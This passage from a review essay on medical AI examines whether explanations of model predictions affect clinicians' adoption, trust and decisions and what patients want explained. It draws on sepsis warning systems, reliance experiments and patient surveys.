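How a tool fits into the working day is probably one of the main causes of its adoption. Duke's earlier pop-ups had interrupted physicians constantly, so the new system had nurses screen the alerts. Clinicians there believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, and most of the software's functions tracked treatment after a diagnosis. TREWS also had a section for ordering and managing treatment, and its users valued its help with deciding whom to see next and coordinating with colleagues. Staff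 might therefore use either system every day for its checklist while placing little trust in its predictions. This weakens the link between trust and adoption that premises 2 and 3 together assume.

Respected colleagues also influence whether clinicians adopt a model. The Duke team included two emergency physicians and the director of emergency nursing, and the TREWS team looked for supporters in each hospital before it switched the system on. A doctor who uses a model because the head of department recommends it does not need an explanation of its predictions, but the head of department may have wanted one. A hospital could therefore need detailed information about a model to convince a few people, who then convince everyone else without it.

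Experience is the cause that clinicians mention most consistently, from the Toronto interviews to TREWS. It helps most when they soon find out whether a prediction was right. Suppose that a doctor receives one sepsis alert a week and confirms 38% of them. After a year, that doctor will have seen about 20 alerts that seemed right and 32 that seemed wrong, usually within days of each alert. A doctor using a four-month prediction of viral failure learns far more slowly, and if a high-risk patient receives extra help and stays well, the doctor can't be sure whether the prediction was wrong or the help worked. Explanations could be more important for such models, because their users have less chance to learn from results.

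Workload affects explanations as well as alerts. Reading a list of factors takes time, and several of the British clinicians said there is none to spare in an emergency. The HIV clinicians, who were planning care over months, showed more interest in details, but they saw a prototype during an interview rather than on a busy clinic day.

Liability gives clinicians the strongest practical reason to want an explanation. In the HIV study, staff who prescribe treatment linked their hesitation to liability and to who makes the decision more often than other staff did. Some TREWS users feared that regulators might use such systems to impose standard treatment even when the doctor disagreed. Since 2015, American hospitals have had to report how well they follow a standard sepsis protocol, which gives their leaders a reason to adopt a warning system whatever their staff think of it. None of these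 studies measured whether fear of liability changes how often clinicians use a model. At Duke, the physician justified the treatment by the patient's condition and did not have to mention the score.

### What would isolate the effect of an explanation

Neither Sepsis Watch nor TREWS shows whether explanations help. Sepsis Watch gave no reasons and TREWS gave a few, but the systems also differed in almost everything else, and neither team compared its own system with and without explanations. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine learning alert or to usual care. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. The trial did not compare alerts with and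 without explanations, so it does not show whether explaining an alert helps.

A hospital with a system like TREWS could run the missing comparison fairly cheaply. It would use the same model, threshold and staff training on every ward, but hide the stars on a randomly chosen half of them. Randomising individual alerts would be simpler but less informative, because doctors would apply what they had learned from starred alerts to unstarred ones. The researchers would count responses to true and false alerts separately, because stars that made doctors more likely to confirm both would raise adoption without improving judgement.

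## Whether explanations change clinicians' trust and decisions

Several research teams have given clinicians a prediction with or without an explanation and recorded their decisions, a comparison that Sepsis Watch and TREWS lacked. Most of these experiments used past or invented cases rather than patients under the clinicians' care. Explanations had a smaller and less predictable effect than premise 3 suggests, and the effect depended heavily on whether the prediction was right.

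### Measuring trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask clinicians how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". To measure reliance, researchers have to look at what clinicians decide. Counting how often a clinician's answer matches the model's can overstate reliance, because a clinician who already knows the right answer will agree with a correct model without relying on it. Comparing the clinician's answers before and after seeing the model's advice is a better measure.

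Suppose that a sonographer looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The model's estimate is 180 days. She looks again and settles on 187. A measure called the weight of advice expresses how far she moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

= (187 − 200) / (180 − 200) = 0.65.

She moved 65% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure exaggerates small changes when the two estimates start close together. If her first estimate had been 181 days, changing it to 183 would give a weight of −2, although two days hardly matter. Researchers therefore usually leave such cases out.

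Whether a weight of 0.65 is appropriate depends on the true age. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) propose judging reliance by whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then moved towards the model. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards a more accurate estimate or does not move towards a less accurate one. Moving towards a less accurate estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a more accurate one is under-reliance. The reliance of the sonographer who moved from 200 to 187 would be classified by the true age as follows.

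| True age (days) | Error of her first estimate | Error of the model | Verdict | Error of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 15 | 5 | Appropriate reliance | 2 |
| 192 | 8 | 12 | Over-reliance | 5 |
| 198 | 2 | 18 | Over-reliance | 11 |

If the true age was 192 days, the test counts her move as a mistake even though it brought her closer to the truth. Nicolson and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to judge whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the result happened to improve. The test is still a little unfair to people who sensibly average two imperfect estimates. It also favors people who copy, since someone who adopts every estimate from a very accurate model will nearly always pass without judging any of them.

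Some decisions have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still test whether doctors accept dangerous advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, for example, describes an experiment in which physicians chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for a simulated patient with sepsis. They then saw a safe or an unsafe recommendation with an explanation and could change their doses.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

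Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician in the United Kingdom to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians assessed the images first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, so none of them had trained to estimate age by eye.

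The model predicts from prototypes, so the explanations showed comparisons it had used to make its predictions. Each comparison highlighted an area of the new image and a similar area of a training image. On average, four comparisons covered 80% of the model's reasoning.

| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
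| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in their own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions cut the average error by about a third. The explanations cut it by a further 1.4 days, but this could be due to chance. They had no significant effect on trust or any measure of reliance. If anything, trust fell: average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, though this could also be due to chance. Only the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates changed significantly when the explanations appeared, and it rose very slightly.

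The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. At the last stage, they failed the test for appropriate reliance about twice as often by not moving towards a better estimate as by moving towards a worse one. Explanations that made them follow the model more would therefore have helped, even without improving their judgement.

The ten clinicians' results varied widely around the average. With explanations, two clinicians reduced their error by 7.1 days each, and one of them went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%. Four clinicians did worse, two of them by more than four days. One of these went from agreeing with the model on 97% of the images to 69%. This clinician said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and had stopped looking at some of the predictions.

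Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the comparisons did not match the way clinicians look at a scan, and several comments support this. One clinician could not understand why some of the comparisons came from pregnancies of a completely different age. The developers had allowed the same image part to count towards several ages, so a comparison could correctly reflect how the model worked and still look like a mistake. Another clinician wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

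No characteristic the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted which clinicians would benefit from the explanations, so it is hard for a hospital to decide in advance who should see them. But clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had usually improved, so a hospital could let clinicians try them and switch them off.

With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The ten individual changes give a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Everyone also saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement and for the rise in confidence. Half of the group could have seen the explanations before the bare predictions, but they might then have remembered what they had learned from the explanations.

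### Radiologists and a language model

A larger experiment found a clear benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group (24 radiologists) had no AI advice, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, as a standard answer (24), a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each (30), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23).

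Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also right 7.2 points more often than those who saw the standard answer, though that interval nearly reaches zero (0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw the standard answer or the list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

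The comparison with the standard answer is the one that bears on explanation, but it is complicated by the fact that asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, a difference of one case in 20. Suppose that every radiologist in the step-by-step group accepted the extra correct diagnosis, and that nobody in the other group found it alone. Accuracy would then be 5 points higher in the step-by-step group even if the explanation had no effect. If half of the other group found it, the gain would be about 2.5 points. Better advice could therefore account for a good part of the 7.2 points, but probably not all of it.

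Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. When they kept only the cases in which the output was equally right or equally wrong in all the formats, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also uses fewer cases, so a real effect would be harder to detect. It is still the cleaner comparison, and the list, which had seemed unhelpful before, did slightly better in it than the reasoning.

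Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes. The rates at which the radiologists followed the advice give only limited support for this.

| The AI's diagnosis and explanation | Standard answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |
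| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

*Share of diagnoses that radiologists followed. For the list, this means the diagnosis at the top.*

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version about as often as the standard answer. The step-by-step version helped them reject wrong diagnoses much better than the list did, but not much better than the standard answer did. Its main advantage over the standard answer was that radiologists accepted more right diagnoses, and this advantage was largest when the explanation contained errors. Radiologists who were checking the steps should have become more doubtful in those cases. Each group's figures come from different cases, so small differences mean little, but radiologists seem to have been persuaded by the explanations more than they checked them.

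The standard answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, while the step-by-step version averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore sometimes compared a short explanation with a long one, which may have made the effect of explaining look smaller than it was. It was also an online study of published cases, in which nobody's treatment depended on the answer.

### How wrong advice changes the result

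An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will improve their decisions if the advice is usually right. Suppose, for example, that doctors follow a model 70% of the time and are right 60% of the time when they ignore it. Suppose also that adding an explanation makes them follow the model 80% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong.

| Share of advice that is right | Doctors' accuracy without explanations | Doctors' accuracy with explanations |
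|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 92% |
| 80% | 74% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 52% |

The explanation is the same in every row and never helps anyone tell good advice from bad. Whether it seems to work depends on how many errors the researchers included. It helps when the model is right more often than the doctors are alone, and does harm when the model is right less often. That is a reason to use an accurate model, but it doesn't show that trust will follow the model's correctness, as premise 5 states.

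*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct diagnostic advice, which puts it at the top of this range. It can show that explanations led people to accept good advice, but not what they would have done with bad advice.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation. A third of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The researchers made up the recommendations but said that each came from a different model, so that clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the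 best (1).

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Correct recommendations raised this to only 0.384, a difference that could have been due to chance, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299. Overall, clinicians with advice scored 0.356, no better than without it. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667.

One type of explanation listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. Another gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A third, used as a placebo, said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. None made a significant difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the list of features scored 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they scored without any advice.

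Jacobs and colleagues showed that wrong advice did harm and that explanations did not protect against it. Clinicians scored 0.298 when wrong advice came without an explanation and 0.262 when it came with a list of features, but the difference was not significant. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the list added to the harm, although people often cite the study as evidence that explanations make bad advice more dangerous.

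An explanation might help more if it exposed a fault that affects all of a model's predictions, as the rules did for asthma and pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with deliberately biased models that came with explanations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation study, reports that in the earlier experiments, on tasks such as medical imaging, explanations did not help physicians identify the biased models. The pneumonia team had seen a rule that covered every patient with asthma, and had time to discuss it. A doctor who sees explanations one patient at a time is much less likely to notice that the same irrelevant feature keeps appearing.

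### What the reviews add up to

Experiments disagree about whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that had measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported that trust rose, three found no effect, and two found that it could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

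Much of the positive evidence is weaker than this count suggests. One of the five studies was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable. The survey measured how these opinions were related but did not test the effect of showing physicians an explanation. In another study, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had raised their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians had taken part. The negative evidence is not much stronger, since one of the three studies that found no effect had only two physicians. Rosenbacke rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

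Reviews have grown much larger since then, but they still count results instead of combining them into one estimate of the effect. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of image models. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations made them less likely to do so in two studies, more likely in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two.

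Both successes used explanations designed to discourage uncritical acceptance, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments. In one of the failures, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it misclassified, which the researchers had chosen deliberately. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but the contrast with the results for trust is worrying, because more trust helps only if it does not extend to wrong predictions.

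The count of 23 studies with better decisions also needs to be read with caution. Among the positive results, Ud Din and colleagues mention a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions and explanatory heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from the heat maps was not significant. If AI with explanations is compared only with no AI, any gain from the predictions is counted as a gain from the explanations. This study was one of only eight that the reviewers considered to have a low risk of bias. The median study had ten clinicians.

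*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 53 of which covered explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these made the output easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in 31 evaluations, in which explanations generally raised trust and confidence but often made the work more demanding.

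There is a fair amount of evidence that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, but it is less certain that they generally do, because small studies with favourable results are easier to publish. There is even less evidence that clinicians place the extra trust in correct predictions.

### Showing an agent's steps

Some newer systems are AI agents, which are language models that can use tools while they work, such as a medical calculator or a literature search. Some agents show the user each step, which gives clinicians more to check than a list of factors or a written argument does. For example, a doctor can open a guideline that the agent cites and see whether the agent has reported it accurately.

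*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a heart rate of 194. A language model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment for her kind of fast heartbeat. With tools, the same model also chose adenosine at first, but then searched the guidelines, found that the drug could dangerously narrow her airways, and switched to verapamil, which was the reference answer.

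Three physicians judged 315 such cases without knowing which system had produced each response. They preferred the agent's reasoning in 84% of cases. They also ranked the final recommendations of three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the agent first in 49% of cases, the same model without tools in 32%, and an older model that showed no reasoning in 19%. The most common reason for trusting the agent's reasoning was that it cited literature or guidelines. When physicians rejected its reasoning, it was usually because the reasoning was circular.

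The agent was also right more often, in 35% of cases compared with about 22% for the same model without tools, so the physicians may have preferred it partly because its answers were better, as with the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning. The researchers could have tested whether seeing the steps mattered by showing all the physicians the agent's answers but only some of them its steps.

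Yan and colleagues report that physicians relied too much on the agent in 24% of the cases where it was wrong, meaning that they ranked its answer first. But the physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, and with accuracy this low, all three systems must often have been wrong on the same case. Ranking the least bad of three wrong answers first is different from giving it to a patient. The figure could overstate or understate how often these physicians would have acted on a wrong recommendation, and nobody measured what they would have done without advice. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, though those mistakes may be harder to notice.

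Clinicians may find it more useful to see where agents disagree than to read a polished argument. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses data on sleep, movement and phone use to predict psychiatric patients' condition at their next visit. Separate agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, then another agent combines their assessments, and the clinician can see where they disagreed. Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared the system with a single agent that gave findings and a conclusion.

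The clinicians rated the group of agents higher for showing alternative interpretations (5.41 against 4.25) and for giving them grounds to challenge the conclusion (5.07 against 4.45). It also did better at helping them tell what they could rely on from what they should check. They did not rate it significantly higher as a clinical reference they could rely on. These results are encouraging because they suggest that the clinicians valued the steps as something they could challenge. One clinician described going back to the patient's data to decide which of two interpretations had better support.

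Another said they would probably not read every exchange, but that "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles" made them more comfortable. This comfort is not well founded, because all the agents ran on the same underlying language model and could easily share a mistake. Their agreement is therefore not like that of several independent doctors. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they collected ratings without testing whether clinicians relied on the right conclusions. The two systems differed in evidence and accuracy as well as in what they displayed.

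### Expertise and the form of the explanation

People with less expertise in a task have more to gain from an explanation, but are perhaps less able to see when it is wrong. Rosenbacke describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists examined X-rays with advice. Marks on the image showing what the advice referred to made the non-radiologists more accurate. They did not significantly help the radiologists, presumably because the radiologists already knew where to look. Trust hardly changed in either group, so the marks seem to have helped by pointing to evidence rather than by making the advice more believable.

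This result concerned correct advice, but a mark in the wrong place could lead a non-specialist to overlook the real problem. Hospitals might want to give explanations mainly to less experienced staff, but these staff also most need protection from persuasive errors.

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity went with higher confidence but lower accuracy, perhaps because these clinicians dismissed good advice as well as bad. The researchers did not randomly assign familiarity, so some other difference between the groups may explain these results.

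The form of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list of five was wrong, radiologists still followed it in at least 63% of cases, about twice as often as they followed a single wrong diagnosis. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make the list look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower on the list, so the radiologists also passed over alternatives they had been shown.

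More detail does not reliably help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer diagnosis in which 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations. The added detail made the output harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced diagnostic accuracy. Across the studies in their review, explanations based on similar examples or familiar medical concepts more often improved decisions, while heat maps and lists of factors mainly improved clinicians' opinions of the system. The fetal age experiment is an exception, because its example-based explanations confused several of the people who saw them.

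Busy clinicians may also skip an explanation or use it to confirm what they already think. Rosenbacke reports that Naiseh and colleagues observed both habits among physicians and pharmacists checking cancer prescriptions. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones. The team proposed interfaces that make users stop and confirm a decision. These might help in a pharmacy but would be hard to justify in an emergency.

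### What clinicians say and what they do

Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians to rate their own trust. This is a limitation because such ratings often don't predict clinicians' behaviour.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' opinions of explanations with their prescriptions. According to Nicolson and colleagues, how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. A hospital that chose between two displays by asking its doctors which was more useful could therefore pick one that has no effect on decisions or one that makes them worse.

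Other experiments had similar results. Radiologists found GPT-4's advice about equally helpful in all three formats, though their accuracy differed between formats. The clinicians most familiar with machine learning rated the antidepressant recommendations more useful than others did but followed them far less. Ud Din and colleagues also cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output.

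The fetal age experiment is the main exception, because the clinicians who called the explanations helpful were mostly those whose estimates had improved. They gave their opinions after seeing many images, when they may have had a sense of how well the explanations fitted what they saw. But only ten people took part, so two or three of them could account for much of the correlation. The experiment is worth repeating because, if the result holds, asking clinicians for an honest rating after they have used explanations would be an easy way to find out whom they help.

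Clinicians' behaviour in an experiment can differ from their behaviour at work, because participants know that someone is watching, have time to read, and cannot hurt a patient. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that showed explained predictions to doctors in real time during patient care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received the output of an accurate image model with heat maps, and they did not change their diagnoses. The study does not show whether they distrusted the model, had no time to look, or had already reached the same conclusion, and each cause would need a different remedy.

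## What patients want explained, and how explanations affect them

Patients usually hear about an AI's prediction from their doctor, if at all, though some now show a chatbot a photograph of a mole and read its answer without a doctor. Most research on patients is about what they would want from medical AI or how much they would trust it. A large experiment has also measured how explanations affect lay people's accuracy. The explanations that improved accuracy most when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong.

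### Explanation against accuracy

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) compares two results that seem to contradict each other. In a survey about AI for diagnosing skin cancer, explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in patients' choices and accuracy for 20.6%. But in two British citizens' juries, 86% to 92% of jurors preferred the most accurate medical system, even though it could not provide explanations. Much of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers asked their questions.

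In the skin cancer survey, 178 patients chose between imaginary systems that differed in five features at once. Researchers use such choices to estimate how much each option adds to a system's appeal, and they usually calculate the weight of a feature as

weight = (appeal of its best option − appeal of its worst option) / (sum of these gaps over all features).

The weight therefore depends on which options the survey offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 20 for accuracy, 26 for explainability and 54 for everything else. Accuracy then has a weight of 20% and explainability 26%. If the survey replaced its worst option for accuracy with a system that misses half of all cancers, the accuracy gap might grow to 60. That would raise accuracy's weight to 43% and lower explainability's to 19%, even though the patients' preferences had not changed.

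The worst option for accuracy in the real survey was "worse than the average dermatologist", which could mean only slightly worse. The worst option for explainability was more alarming, because the AI gave no reasons and its clinical trial had failed to show that it paid attention to biologically relevant structures. Patients who rejected that option may have wanted evidence that the system was sound more than an explanation of their own result.

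A Danish survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), asked only about systems at least as accurate as a trained professional. Respondents could not show how strongly they would object to a less accurate one, so the survey could easily understate how much they cared about accuracy.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 36 jurors, chosen to resemble the English population, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing three kinds of system. They then voted on which one organisations should use in each of four situations.

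| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

*Votes out of 36.*

The jurors could not vote for a system that was both highly accurate and explainable. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can sometimes be explainable without being less accurate, as with the additive pneumonia model. The votes are therefore more relevant to software that reads scans than to a risk score based on blood tests.

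The jurors also rated how important explanations were. For kidney matching, 13 of the 36 said it was fairly or very important for an individual to get one, but 33 voted for the system that gave none. People can want an explanation and still give it up for a better chance of a correct decision. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found a similar result when participants used a slider to trade explainability against accuracy. The instructions also told them that more accurate AI is often less explainable.

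The difference between medicine and the other fields may be partly due to who the witnesses were. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than people who would be assessed with them.

In a survey that Hekler and Buettner cite, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was more than 98% accurate, and 76.6% with one that was 90% accurate. Hekler and Buettner say that patients put explainability first even when it reduces accuracy. But the survey doesn't show that anyone would accept lower accuracy in return for an explanation, because both systems were unexplainable.

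Reliability mattered most in the largest of these studies. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 3,030 people in Germany short descriptions of a hospital that used AI, and varied the details at random. For diagnosis, support was 1.48 points lower on a seven-point scale when the AI made more mistakes than doctors, compared with when it made fewer. Support was 0.86 points lower when doctors could not trace the AI's decisions and nobody monitored it, compared with when doctors could trace its decisions and monitored it constantly.

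That second figure probably overstates the demand for explanation, because an unmonitored system would worry people even if its decisions were well explained. The description also concerned how well doctors, rather than patients, could trace the decisions. When doctors could partly trace the decisions and monitored the AI from time to time, support fell by only 0.18 points.

### What an explanation would be for

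Some jurors thought a patient offered a kidney had little use for an explanation. They compared the offer to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors still thought a doctor's job included telling patients about a transplant decision and answering their questions. For stroke, they noted that doctors today don't usually explain how they reached the diagnosis.

Jurors who voted for partial explanation in the medical cases hoped it would help patients to avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. The system they chose would not have met those hopes, because it showed which factors mattered to the decision but not how. Even with a full explanation, patients would not have learned which factors to change, as with the blood pressure drugs in the PREDICT model.

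Hekler and Buettner cite research suggesting that patients are more interested in what a prediction means for their health and treatment than in how the computer arrived at it. If so, the explanations that software usually offers cover something few patients ask about. A doctor can explain what a prediction means for a patient's health and treatment without knowing how the model works, as long as someone has tested what the prediction means for similar patients.

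### Performance, oversight and official approval

Patients can also judge a system by who has checked it. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI would make a first diagnosis from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits whose features varied at random, chose one visit from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

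| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
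| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Trust ratings followed much the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues did not vary explainability, so their results can't show whether it matters more or less than the features they did vary. Some of the measured effect of involving a clinician may even come from the appeal of an explanation, because a patient who meets a clinician can ask what the diagnosis means. But the results do show that people will trust a diagnosis more without learning anything about the reasons for it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of premise 3.

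These preferences are only partly reassuring. Respondents reacted no worse to an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than to one whose training data they knew nothing about. Many may not have realised that unrepresentative data could make an AI worse at diagnosing a rash on dark skin, or they may have assumed the data was unrepresentative when they were told nothing about it.

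Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The labels varied in eight kinds of information. Four pieces of information each made patients 14.1% to 19.3% more likely to pick a device as the one they trusted: regulatory approval, high accuracy, a statement that the patient's own clinician had verified the results, and evidence that the AI improved on usual care. Patients who rated the labels one at a time also reported more trust and a greater intention to use the device when this information appeared.

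Zhu and colleagues chose the eight kinds of information from earlier interviews in which patients and clinicians discussed what they needed to know. None of the eight explained a particular alert. This is weak evidence that patients do not think first of explanations for single results, but a label describes a device before it has produced any results. A patient whose watch has just warned of an irregular heartbeat might well ask why.

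Information about data privacy had less influence, but this result also depends on the options compared. Every label included one of two privacy rules: the device shared data only if the patient agreed, or shared it unless the patient objected. For clinician oversight, the researchers compared labels that included it with labels that left it out. The small effect of privacy information shows that patients did not care much about the difference between the two rules, but they might still reject a device with no privacy at all.

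### Trust in a doctor who uses AI

Most patients will encounter medical AI through a doctor. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each read six medical scenarios, one of them about a loved one in intensive care. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The researchers told participants that calculators can easily explain their predictions because they use simple maths, whereas AI "cannot always explain the rules it used".

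Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 0.59 times as high with AI as with a calculator. For example, if 80% of those who either trusted or distrusted the recommendation trusted it with a calculator, about 70% would trust it with AI. The odds of following the advice fell much less, to 0.84 times those with a calculator. If 80% would follow the advice with a calculator, about 77% would follow it with AI.

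The doctor's recommendation mattered far more. The odds of following advice to go home with suspected heart failure were about a quarter of the odds of accepting treatment for sepsis. If 80% accepted the sepsis treatment, 49% would follow the advice to go home.

The doctor with a risk calculator was the most popular choice in every scenario except depression, where slightly more participants preferred the doctor alone. Between 18% and 21% preferred the doctor with AI. Rossi and colleagues conclude that patients prefer doctors who work with explainable support. That may be true, but the calculators and AI differed in more than explainability. "Risk calculator" sounds more modest than "artificial intelligence", and simple maths may seem less likely to go wrong. The survey would have needed to include an AI with explainable predictions to show whether explainability accounted for the preference.

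The written comments suggest that transparency was not respondents' main concern. Of the 1,172 people who commented on AI, 21 mainly raised transparency and 100 mainly raised accuracy and errors, even though they had just read in the survey that AI can't always explain itself.

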